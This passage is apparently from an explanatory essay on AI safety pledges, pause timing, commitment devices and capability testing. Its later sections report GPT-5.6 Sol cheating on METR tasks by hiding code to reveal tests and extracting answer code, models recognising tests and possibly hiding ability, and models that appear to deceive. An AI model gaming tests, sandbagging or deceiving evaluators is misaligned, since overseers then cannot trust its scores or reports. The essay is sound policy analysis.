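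Gan allows 12 months of delay on top of the original 18, so the lab has 30 months. The learning time is inversely proportional to research productivity. It is 17.2 months at the fitted productivity and more than 34 months at half of it. To finish within 30 months, the lab needs at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the fitted productivity. A regulator that can't rule out a lower figure can't guarantee both the cap and the deadline, whatever rule it chooses. If the country could accept only six months of delay, the minimum would rise to 0.72.

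These figures assume an all-out effort from the first day. If the lab instead keeps safety research at its usual share for a year before making that effort, it learns only as much in that year as it would in 4.4 months of full effort. Its total falls from 30 months of full effort to the equivalent of 22.4, and the break-even point rises to 0.77. At the end of that year its models would still be below the cap, which the full-speed lab crosses in month 13.1, so a pledge triggered by the cap would not yet have required anything.

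### Learn, then replay

Learning about safety in the minimum time leaves no computing power for developing the models. Gan's "learn-then-replay" plan would let a lab do both. For a year, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research, and its models get no stronger. It then follows its original development path exactly, one year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the same capability research takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to more safety research.

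Under this plan, the lab keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At 0.69, the lab gains 1.96 units of knowledge in the year of learning and 2.78 during the replay. The total of 4.74 is just enough for the last step, where advancing adds as much hazard as operating does. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't tell whether any plan would work.

At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This comparison understates the plan's benefit because the 75 percent figure is based on the fitted research productivity. At that same productivity, the plan leaves a 2 percent probability.

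The drawback for customers is that they get no service for 30 months. Over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value of the services they would have had, because most of that value comes after the lab has finished. But a company with no sales for two and a half years would probably need outside money to survive.

A regulator who could rule out anything below the fitted productivity could choose a plan that takes fewer services from customers, with 7.5 months of learning followed by a replay in which customers get 39 percent of the computing power. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of services over five years, though still about half over the first two. This plan leaves an 8 percent risk at the fitted productivity. Measuring how well safety research works could therefore prevent a large loss of services, and a developer can begin measuring long before it reaches a threshold.

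The plan works because knowledge gained early still protects stronger models. If half of that knowledge lost its value by the end of development, the year-long version would need productivity 7% above the fitted value.

### An early pause or a late one

To compare dates for a pause, Gan weighs what a month of learning saves against what it costs. Let m be the knowledge gained in a month, A the total hazard still ahead, and w the monthly hazard of operating the current model. A short pause lowers the risk if

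m × A > w.

A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. At the start, a month of research at the usual share reduces the hazard by about 0.086 × 1.386, or 0.119, and adds only 0.002. This advantage shrinks as development goes on and disappears shortly before month 16, because by then the current model is itself dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

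This calculation assumes that research is equally productive throughout and that knowledge keeps its value. Gan relaxes both assumptions for a 12-month pause in which the lab moves the computing power it uses for capabilities into safety research, then resumes its original development path.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
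|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when later research is much more productive and early knowledge fades, and even then it lowers the risk by just three percentage points. Month 9.2 is also early in terms of capability, since the lab is halfway through the 18 months but has covered less than a fifth of the capability range.

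A cap on the hazard rate can greatly narrow the range of dates on which a pause can start. With the assumptions in the last row and a looser cap of 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. A lab that starts earlier hasn't learned enough to protect its final models, and one that starts later has already broken the cap. If a lab pledges to pause at a threshold, the trigger would have to fall within this window of just over two months.

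### What a trigger achieves

Gan also simulates the AI Futures Project's proposals, adjusting each to use a year of delay. His version of the cap is close to a threshold-triggered pledge. The lab goes at full speed until it reaches the cap, then slows just enough to stay there and uses the computing power it saves for safety research. He adds a rule that diverts computing power from customers to safety research and causes no delay. The table shows the probability of catastrophe under each rule, with full speed always giving 75 percent.

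| Rule | Fitted productivity | Half as productive throughout | Productivity triples by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 40% | 12% |
| Pause, with capability computing moved to safety | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Pause, with all computing power for customers | 63% | 67% | 62% |
| Older models for AI research | 68% | 81% | 56% |
| Cap on the hazard rate | 65% | 96% | 10% |
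| Extra safety research paid for by customers | 46% | 60% | 39% |

At the fitted productivity, the cap does little good because the lab reaches it in month 13.1 and stays there for almost 17 months while the hazard adds up. The other pause rules show that how the lab uses the year matters more than the year itself, and that sending all the computing power to customers wastes most of the opportunity.

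The cap does best of all when safety research becomes three times as productive, and worst when research is weak throughout. A pledge to act only at a threshold therefore relies on safety research improving greatly as models do. Minimum shares are a safer choice because they work fairly well in every column. Across ten versions of the safety technology, they lower the risk by 15 to 71 percentage points, while the cap's effect ranges from a 24-point increase to a 74-point reduction.

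The monthly cap can also make the total risk look smaller than it is. A lab that stayed exactly at the cap of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would keep its promise, but the probability of catastrophe over that period would reach 77 percent.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The probabilities are one group's judgments, and others are much less worried. Gan cites a forecasting group that puts the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates for extremely bad outcomes are 5 to 10 percent. He reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, tightening the cap in proportion each time, and found the same limits of 0.57 and 0.69. With the original cap, the lab would need less knowledge.

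The speed of development has more effect on when to pause. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, and both assumptions that favour waiting hold, the best time to start the pause moves to month 26. Waiting until then lowers the risk by six points more than pausing at once. If the lab keeps all its knowledge, it should still pause at the start.

Gan assumes that the lab obeys the rule and that someone can measure the hazard rate, which nobody can do now. He also assumes that a step is equally dangerous however quickly the lab takes it. If rapid steps are more dangerous, a lab that resumes with much more computing power could lose some of the safety it gained by pausing.

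The rival is only a deadline in this model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competing labs. Three competing labs get through the period in 18 months, whereas a common rule that served their joint interest would extend it to 69 months. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than under a rule that binds them all. One company's pledge to pause at a threshold has the same weakness.

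A company that must keep up with its competitors could instead divert computing power from its customers to safety research. Gan examines this option in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In the paper, customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the 18 months, and the lab puts relatively more into safety early on. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any model. The gain is large and the measure needs no trigger, but a regulator would have trouble telling safety research from capability research.

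### Bostrom's case for a late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives nearly the opposite advice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He often favours moving quickly until very capable AI exists, then pausing briefly before full deployment. He counts only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. If superintelligence raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it at once would be better for them than never launching it, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent. That figure comes from solving (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone.

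The 97 percent figure applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. To decide how long to wait, Bostrom compares the risk that safety work removes with the deaths that occur during the delay. Damon Binder made a similar comparison in 2021 in *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, and was surprised how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational.

Suppose launching now carries a 20 percent risk, and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a safe launch by 4 percentage points. But with a life expectancy of 40 years, about 2.5 percent of people die during that year and lose an 80 percent chance of a much longer life, which is an average loss of 2 percentage points. Waiting is therefore worthwhile at first. After about three years the risk is near 10 percent, and the gain from waiting another year roughly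 equals the loss.

Bostrom then discounts future years of life at 3 percent a year, or 1.5 percent in a low case. This shrinks the value of living for centuries but hardly changes how much dying soon matters. A high discount rate therefore favours postponing the risky launch, whereas in the rule for buying a safeguard it favoured postponing the protection. The effect reverses if life after superintelligence would be far better than life now, because each year of waiting then reduces the discounted value of that better life.

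Bostrom bases his case for a late pause on what he calls a "safety windfall", the rapid safety progress that becomes possible once the system exists. Researchers can then test the system itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work, instead of studying only its weaker predecessors. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. Speeding up earlier development can also be worthwhile, because it brings the windfall sooner.

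Gan's calculations allow for more productive research later, yet they mostly favour an early start. One reason is that a paused system in Gan's model stays in use and remains dangerous. In Bostrom's model, AI causes a catastrophe only when someone launches it, so researchers can study a finished system without running that risk. At the end of Gan's full-speed path, just operating the system for a month would bring a roughly 45 percent chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's late pause makes sense if a lab can securely contain the finished system. If the system could escape or a thief could copy it, the lab needs much of its safety knowledge before the pause begins.

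Bostrom's argument leaves out future generations. In a note introducing the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he set aside the perspective of minimizing existential risk and that an overall judgment must include other factors. Anyone who also counts people not yet born would accept a longer delay for the same reduction in risk. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 445* that even the late pause is risky in Bostrom's account.

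Bostrom says his models do not imply particular policies, and he lists ways a pause could backfire. An early pause might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. Work might move to less careful developers, or a temporary pause might become permanent. These are reasons to time a pause carefully, but most of them do not apply to giving safety research more computing power today.

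His plan does support one kind of threshold-triggered pledge, a promise to pause once a sufficiently capable system exists. He would let evidence determine the length of the pause instead of fixing it in advance. In his simulation of safety tests, the probability that a system fails a test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20 percent risk passes four times in five, so the lab has to keep testing as it makes the system safer. The lab would also have to delay deployment just when the potential rewards were greatest.

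## Why a promise about later is easier to make and to break

Bostrom's late pause would require a developer to hold back its most valuable product just after finishing it. A developer can sincerely promise this years ahead and still decide against it when the time comes. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it looks best when someone makes it but not when they have to carry it out. This can happen to a perfectly rational planner, and it happens more easily to people who give extra weight to the present.

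### How a rational planner breaks a promise

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can miss its own goals by doing what is best at every moment. Its simplest example is a flood plain. The government would rather nobody lived there, so it announces that it won't build levees. But people know that the government will want to protect any houses already there, so they build them anyway, and the government then builds the levees.

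Suppose living on a flood plain is worth 10 to the residents, levees cost 30, and floods would do 50 in damage without them. Once the houses are built, the government spends 30 on levees to prevent 50 in damage, which leaves society 20 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. If the government could bind itself never to build levees, nobody would move in, so it would never have to leave anyone unprotected.

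In Kydland and Prescott's account, the problem arises because people act on what they expect the government to do, and they have already acted by the time it decides. They stress that short-sightedness isn't the cause, since the government in their model considers the whole future at every step. The committee that awarded them the 2004 Nobel Prize pointed to the same problem in decisions on tax rates and monetary policy.

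A company's promise to pause can fail because its own divisions don't believe it. Suppose a product division can build a safeguard early for 10. If the safeguard isn't ready when the model reaches the threshold, the company can pause and lose 60 in sales, or release the model anyway and bear 40 in expected damage. It releases the model because 40 is less than 60. A division that foresees this, and answers only for its own budget and sales, doesn't spend the 10. If the division believed the company would pause, it would spend the 10 to protect 60 in sales, and the company would never have to pause. The safeguard would cost the company 10, instead of the 40 in expected damage it bears when the division doesn't believe the promise.

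### Present bias

Present bias means giving extra weight to whatever happens immediately. *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) describes a leading model of it by the economist David Laibson. In the model, people discount each later period in the ordinary way, then multiply the value of everything that isn't immediate by a further factor well below 1.

Suppose a developer has a yearly discount factor of 0.95 and a present-bias factor of 0.7. A safeguard costs 80 and brings a benefit of 100 a year after the developer pays for it.

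- Seen in advance, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future, so the 0.7 applies to both and doesn't affect the comparison. Measured at the date of payment, the benefit is worth 0.95 × 100 = 95. That is more than 80, so the developer makes the pledge.
- When the cost falls due, it counts in full. The benefit is still a year away and counts for only 0.7 × 0.95 × 100 = 66.5. That is less than 80, so the developer breaks the pledge.

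This developer keeps any pledge that costs less than 66.5, makes and then breaks any that costs between 66.5 and 95, and never makes one that costs more. It would therefore keep a promise to adopt low-cost safeguards later, but Karnofsky thought a developer should adopt those early anyway and reserve its pledges for the hard ones.

Ordinary discounting doesn't produce this reversal. Without present bias, a developer with a yearly discount factor of 0.75 values the benefit at 75 both in advance and on the day, so it never makes the pledge. The high discount rates of young companies can explain why they put off safeguards, but not why they would promise them and then change their minds.

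In an early experiment by Ainslie and Haendel, described by Milkman and colleagues, most people preferred a hypothetical $50 immediately to $100 in six months. When both payments were a year further away, most preferred the $100. Studies with real money found the same pattern. Some subjects in those studies may have doubted that the experimenter would pay later, but people also show it when they choose films and groceries.

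### Agreeing to a policy that starts in two years

Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Future lock-in*, ran four experiments on choices that people think they should make but don't want to. They picked five such policies:

- saving more
- giving more to charity
- raising the price of petrol to reduce pollution
- limiting fishing, which would make seafood dearer
- moving the participant's employer to a more profitable region where the participant would not want to live

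In the experiment on policies of this kind, half of the participants were told that a programme would start in the distant future, for example in two years, and the other half that it would start as soon as possible. Support was stronger in the first group, partly because the delay changed how people pictured the policy. They thought of a higher petrol price as a way to cut pollution when it was far off, but thought about paying more for petrol when it was soon.

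Changing the wording can have a similar effect. The Notre Dame Center for Ethical Leadership's *To Think More Ethically, Stay Focused on the Future* summarizes a variant in which participants read a description of an environmental policy that drew attention to either the present or the future. Those who read the future-focused description were more willing to accept the costs.

Anna Breman found a similar pattern among people who already gave to a charity every month and had agreed to give more. Those whose increase would begin in two months raised their donations by 32 percent more than those whose increase would begin in one month.

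These results are about agreeing to a promise, which is easier than keeping it. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Help People Do the Right Thing*, Rogers recommends the method to nonprofits and legislators who want support for worthy causes. The same method would help anyone collecting signatures for an AI safety pledge, whether or not the signatories later keep it. In *Beware Commitment*, Hanson more cynically suggests that people evolved to voice ideals about distant matters, which makes a good impression, and to act practically when the matter is close. The evolutionary explanation is speculative, but it fits the experiments.

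### A deferred promise that people kept

Some promises about later do hold. In *Save More Tomorrow*, Thaler and Benartzi (2001) studied a manufacturing company whose employees saved little for retirement. An investment consultant met 286 of the 315 eligible employees and advised them to save more, usually by at most 5 percent of their pay. Only 79 agreed. He offered the other 207 a plan that would raise their saving rate by 3 percentage points at every pay rise, starting about three months later, and 162 (78 percent) joined.

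After three pay rises, 80 percent of those who joined were still in the plan, and their average saving had grown from 3.5 to 11.6 percent of pay in 28 months. The version of *Save More Tomorrow* published in 2004 covers a fourth pay rise, by which time 80 percent were still enrolled and average saving had reached 13.6 percent.

Thaler and Benartzi did not assign employees to the plan at random, but those who joined seem unlikely to have been about to save more anyway, since all of them had just refused to. Good intentions alone also achieve much less than the plan did. In a survey that Thaler and Benartzi cite, 35 percent of the people who thought they saved too little planned to save more within a few months. Four months later, 86 percent of them had changed nothing.

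By contrast, employees in the plan didn't have to do anything further. The company raised their contributions automatically, and although anyone could leave at any time, few did. Thaler and Benartzi credit the same inertia that usually keeps people from saving. It also helped that the increases came with pay rises. These averaged a little over 3 percent, so the plan used up nearly all of each rise but did not cut into the pay that people were used to. The plan was still fragile in one respect, since most of the employees who left between the second and third rises worked for a single supervisor, who apparently disapproved of it.

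Offering a delay can also backfire. Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Save More Today or Tomorrow*, analysed mailings to 5,196 employees at four American universities. About half, chosen at random, were offered only the chance to start saving more immediately, and 7.5 percent did. The rest could also choose to start two to six months later, and the share who started immediately was 1.9 percentage points lower. By the following June there was no clear difference between the groups in how many people had increased their saving, so the extra option mainly led people to start later. Average saving over the period was about a sixth lower in the group offered the delay, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

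Follow-up experiments suggested a reason. People inferred that the matter wasn't urgent when they saw "now" and "later" side by side, but that it was urgent when they were offered "later" only after turning down "now". The consultant in Thaler and Benartzi's study had made his offers in that order. If developers react as savers do, a government should first ask them to adopt a safeguard immediately, and accept a pledge only from those that refuse.

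### What a safety pledge lacks

All these studies looked at individuals, not firms, so we can't use the results to estimate how often developers will break their pledges. A company has a board, lawyers and a budget process, which may correct one manager's impatience. But Benjamin and Laibson argue in *Good Policies For Bad Governments* that politicians and policymakers have the same biases as private citizens, and company leaders probably have them too. Competition also gives companies a reason to break a promise even if they have no present bias, so the flood plain example is a better guide to their behavior than the savings plan.

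The savings plan is still a useful design to compare with safety pledges, which typically have almost none of the features that made the plan work.

| | Savings plan | Typical safety pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A scheduled pay rise | Test results that company staff have to interpret |
| If nobody does anything | Saving goes up | Training and release go ahead |
| Source of the money | New income | Sales that the company was counting on |
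| Effect on rivals | None | They may take the lead |

A developer could copy some features of the savings plan by blocking every release by default until a named executive signs a statement that the safeguard works. The executive could still sign too readily, just as employees could leave the plan, but the decision would be on record.

A company could also promise safety researchers a share of future growth. Suppose it has 100 units of computing power, uses 5 for safety research, and pledges 15 percent of every increase to safety. When its computing power doubles, safety research has 20 units out of 200, or 10 percent. After a second doubling it has 50 out of 400, or 12.5 percent. The other teams go from 95 units to 180 and then 350, so they never have to give anything up. At the six-month doubling time in Gan's model, the two doublings take a year. Such a pledge suits research and monitoring,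 but it doesn't help with a halt in training, because a halt would hurt the company even if its budget were growing.

### The suspicion that nobody expects to stop

Some critics think threshold-triggered pledges became popular because they require nobody to stop now. A company that would refuse to halt today may agree to halt later, expecting that it can always argue the time hasn't come. Managers who do foresee a halt probably imagine a short one, in which engineers fix the problem and go back to training, rather than years of research into whether the whole method is safe.

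The critics also expect strong pressure to resume after an alarm goes off. They think people who want to continue will look for the smallest fix that justifies it and argue that a more reckless rival would otherwise take the lead, and that the alarm will come to seem normal as the weeks pass.

Outsiders have difficulty finding out how much delay a company would really accept. Employees who gave an honest figure might make their employer look reckless. Safety advocates outside the companies may also avoid the subject, for fear that discussing modest measures will lead companies to offer nothing better. As a result, companies seem more likely to adopt demanding safeguards than they are. If a company will tolerate only a few weeks of delay, researchers would do more good by working on safeguards that fit within that time than by planning for a pause of several years.

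Even so, a pledge doesn't have to be very reliable to be worth having. Suppose campaigners can get either a safeguard today that removes 20 percent of a future danger, or a company's pledge that would remove 80 percent if kept. The pledge is the better choice if the company is more than 25 percent likely to keep it. If the pledge instead persuades legislators to drop a law that would have removed 40 percent of the danger, the company must be more than 50 percent likely to keep it for the pledge to be the better choice.

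One way to judge how likely companies are to act is to imagine that a developer had promised in 2020 to pause if a model appeared to deceive people or only pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since behaved in ways that look like both, and development has continued. Some critics therefore want companies to act as if they had made such promises, pausing until safety researchers agree on the necessary protections and the companies have installed them. These critics argue that doubts about whether a model really meets the old condition don't justify continuing, because pausing is meant to deal with models that might be dangerous.

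Hindsight can skew the test, because anyone who invents an old trigger today knows what models have done since and can choose one that models have met. Some sensible triggers would also have turned out to be poor signs of danger. For instance, a model that misleads a tester in a contrived experiment may be unable to do any harm outside it. The test is more informative when a company wrote the trigger down in advance.

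People can also be right to change their minds. Hanson warns that a commitment made from a distance can enforce ideals formed without knowing the practical details. When a developer drops a pledge, it therefore matters what it has learned since making it. Evidence that a model is less dangerous than expected is a good reason to revise a trigger, but the expense of a pause is not, because the developer already knew a pause would be expensive when it made the pledge.

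### What an unenforceable pledge can still do

Defenders of these pledges reply that even a pledge without legal force makes a developer prepare. To apply a threshold, a company needs staff and tools to test for it, and someone with the authority to order a halt. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Milkman and colleagues similarly note that delaying the start of a law gives the people affected more time to prepare.

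Preparation can even lead the developer to keep a promise it would otherwise break. Suppose it lowers the cost of the safeguard in the earlier example from 80 to 60. When the safeguard is due, the developer still values the benefit at 66.5, so it goes ahead without outside pressure. If the preparation costs 5 and is done a year in advance, the developer values the later saving of 20 at 0.7 × 0.95 × 20 = 13.3, so even a present-biased company has reason to pay for it.

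This defence holds only if the company prepares. Outsiders can check some of that long before any threshold is reached by asking whom the company has hired, what it has built and whether it has rehearsed a halt. Legislators can also use a pledge as a draft for a law, as Amodei hoped. California partly did this when it required large developers to follow their own frameworks.

### What could make a promise binding

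A developer that can rewrite its pledge at will can escape it without technically breaking it, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause. For the pledge to be binding, something has to make breaking or rewriting it worse for the developer than keeping it.

In the example, the developer gains 80 − 66.5 = 13.5 by breaking its pledge, so an immediate penalty of more than 13.5 would deter it. If a court imposes the penalty a year later, present bias shrinks the penalty's weight too, so it has to exceed 13.5 / 0.665, or about 20.3. A deposit that the developer pays in advance and forfeits as soon as it breaks the pledge would therefore work better than the threat of a lawsuit.

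Some people accept such restrictions voluntarily. When a bank in the Philippines offered former clients an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or goal of their choice, 28 percent accepted, although it paid no extra interest. According to Milkman and colleagues, clients who received the offer saved 81 percent more over a year than those who didn't. But most of the clients who received the offer turned it down, and a company with impatient investors might well do the same.

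A contract could provide for the deposit, but the two sides to a contract can agree to cancel it. If a developer promises a customer not to release an unguarded model, both may want the release once the model exists. So the other party should be someone who gains nothing from the release, such as a trustee who must give the deposit to charity.

A gentler device is a notice period, which lets the developer weaken its pledge only with, say, a year's warning. The developer then has to decide while the cost and benefit of the safeguards are both still in the future. At that point the benefit looks larger than the cost, so it leaves the pledge alone. By the time the cost is due, it is too late to change the terms. A notice period corrects present bias but does nothing about competition. It also prevents the developer from quickly correcting a real mistake, unless an outsider can approve an exception.

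A law can bind all the companies in a country. Kydland and Prescott note that people build on a flood plain only because no law forbids it. Such a law works because it applies before the houses are built. The equivalent for AI is to require a working safeguard before a developer trains a model or takes orders for it, when stopping is still easy. A threat to halt a finished product is less believable because customers and investors are by then counting on it. Benjamin and Laibson, however, are wary of any plan that depends on a benign government. They prefer measures that steer people while leaving them a choice. For AI, that is closer to blocking releases by default than to banning them.

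Outside auditors would remove the easiest way to break a promise, which is to deny that the model has reached the threshold. But an auditor the company pays and can dismiss faces much the same pressure as an employee. Auditors would need full access to the tests, a fixed term and the right to publish their findings. They also can't stop a release on their own, so their findings should trigger a consequence, such as the loss of the deposit.

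Companies that still fear losing to a rival can make their pledges conditional on one another. In an invented example with two companies, a pause by either one spares each of them 12 in expected damage. A company that pauses alone loses 30 in sales, so it ends up 18 worse off. If both pause, each loses only 10 in sales and avoids 24 in damage, a gain of 14. But a company that continues while its rival pauses gains 20 in sales and still avoids 12 in damage, a gain of 32, so without an agreement neither will pause. If each promises to pause only if the other does, and can quickly see whether the other has paused, each chooses between a gain of 14 and no gain.

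Conditional pledges get harder to arrange as the number of companies grows. If ten companies must all join and each independently has a 90 percent chance of doing so, the agreement has about a 35 percent chance of taking effect. The companies could instead agree to pause once those with 80 percent of the computing power have joined. That is easier to achieve, but companies outside the agreement can then take customers from those that pause.

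## Can a crossing be seen in time?

Deposits, auditors and conditional pledges only work if somebody notices that a model has reached the threshold. A developer that postpones a safeguard also needs to notice early enough to build that safeguard. Capability tests are getting harder to run and interpret, and the link between training compute and danger weakens every year.

### How a test puts a model below the line

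To rule out a dangerous ability, a developer has to find a task that the ability requires and the model fails, so it tests the model on harder and harder tasks. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), distinguishes this from running some tests and publishing the scores. Scores alone show some of a model's abilities but not their upper limit. He thinks companies easily confuse the two approaches when they write for the public.

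An older example is METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR had already judged that small steps beyond GPT-5 were unlikely to produce a model that could automate AI research or spread copies of itself outside human control, and it considered the new model such a step. The argument didn't depend on a precise figure, since even the top of the range was under six hours.

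The argument fails once a model passes every task, because the testers then know only that its limit lies above the hardest one. Passing doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, because good answers on a test don't prove that a novice could use it to make a weapon. To find that out, researchers have to run trials in which people attempt laboratory work with the model's help. Painter thought the field was already moving toward such trials in early 2025.

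When developers say they "cannot rule out" a crossing, they usually mean that the model has passed the quick tests and nobody has finished the slow ones. If the slow tests take six months, a developer that waits for proof of danger starts building its safeguard six months later than one that starts when the quick tests can no longer rule it out.

### Where the tests run out

In January, METR (2026) expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. It put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, but the upper end of the range was 2.3 times as high.

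The new tasks also changed the trend. The time horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024 when measured with the old tasks, and every 89 days with the new ones. Getting from 320 minutes to a 40-hour working week takes just under three doublings, which is about ten and a half months at the old rate and eight and a half at the new one. A developer using this trend to forecast a crossing would have lost two months of preparation because the test changed.

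The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had bigger surprises with the pace of AI's cyber abilities. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* An eightfold increase takes 24 months at the first rate and about 14 at the second. The ten-month difference is longer than the filter's lead time in the invented schedule.

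Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Even if those six were a random sample of all such tasks, a model that passed them all could have a true success rate as low as 61 percent, because 0.61^6 is about 5 percent. It would have to pass 14 in a row before the testers could be 95 percent confident of a success rate above 80 percent. AISI warns that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

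AISI can still measure these models' time horizons only by limiting each model to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per task. Without that limit, the success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. In its simulated attacks on company networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably improve with more. A fixed limit makes models comparable over the years, but attackers don't have to respect it, so a trigger based on these scores would go off late.

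The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but timing five experts on one 40-hour task takes 200 hours of their work. METR added much longer tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models now finish tasks about a working week long and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

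### Cheating, and models that recognise a test

A model can also get a good score without doing the task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

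| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. A trigger set at 40 hours would have gone off under two of the three treatments.

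METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considered none of these figures robust. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task. But finding a hole in a testing system is a skill that is useful for cyberattacks, so counting cheating as failure could hide the ability that a cyber threshold is meant to measure.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The conclusion was probably right, but this argument is weaker than watching a model fail. It depends on abilities improving smoothly, so it would be least reliable during a sudden jump, when an early warning is most valuable.

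Testers also have to consider whether a model recognises that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its testing environment. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide some of its ability, so a low score doesn't prove inability. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of the biological tests. thezvi worries that models may be holding back in such tests, though the lower scores alone aren't enough to tell.

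METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour and shared it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. To tell whether a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour, an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which a test shortly before release doesn't provide.

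### When a test exaggerates

Some errors set off the trigger too early. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes a widely used index of AI capabilities. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of that index.

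OpenAI's internal figures partly support Naam. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's AI agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, whereas on METR's tasks the success rate is 50 percent for those lasting about a week. The agents' success rate also varied greatly with the kind of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing code to run finished models.

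The same figures have risen quickly, though. In March the agents completed 23 percent of tasks that take two to four hours, and by October 35 percent of tasks twice as long. Naam replies that growth measured at an 80 percent success rate was much slower from June to October than METR's chart would predict. Both can be true, because a model may sometimes succeed at long tasks well before it does so reliably.

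How much this matters depends on the threshold. Automating AI research involves messy work, so a benchmark result could trigger those safeguards years early. It matters less for breaking into computers, because the harmful tasks are ones a computer can score, and an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need an 80 percent success rate.

### Measuring the company instead

Painter expects that developers will have to replace some test scores with other triggers, such as incident reports or how much a company uses its own models for research. METR has since tried something similar. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

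METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace, according to a quotation in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If a pledge took effect at double the earlier pace, nobody could say with confidence whether Anthropic had reached the trigger. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it was hard to know by how much.

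Outsiders can't settle the question either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the dispute.

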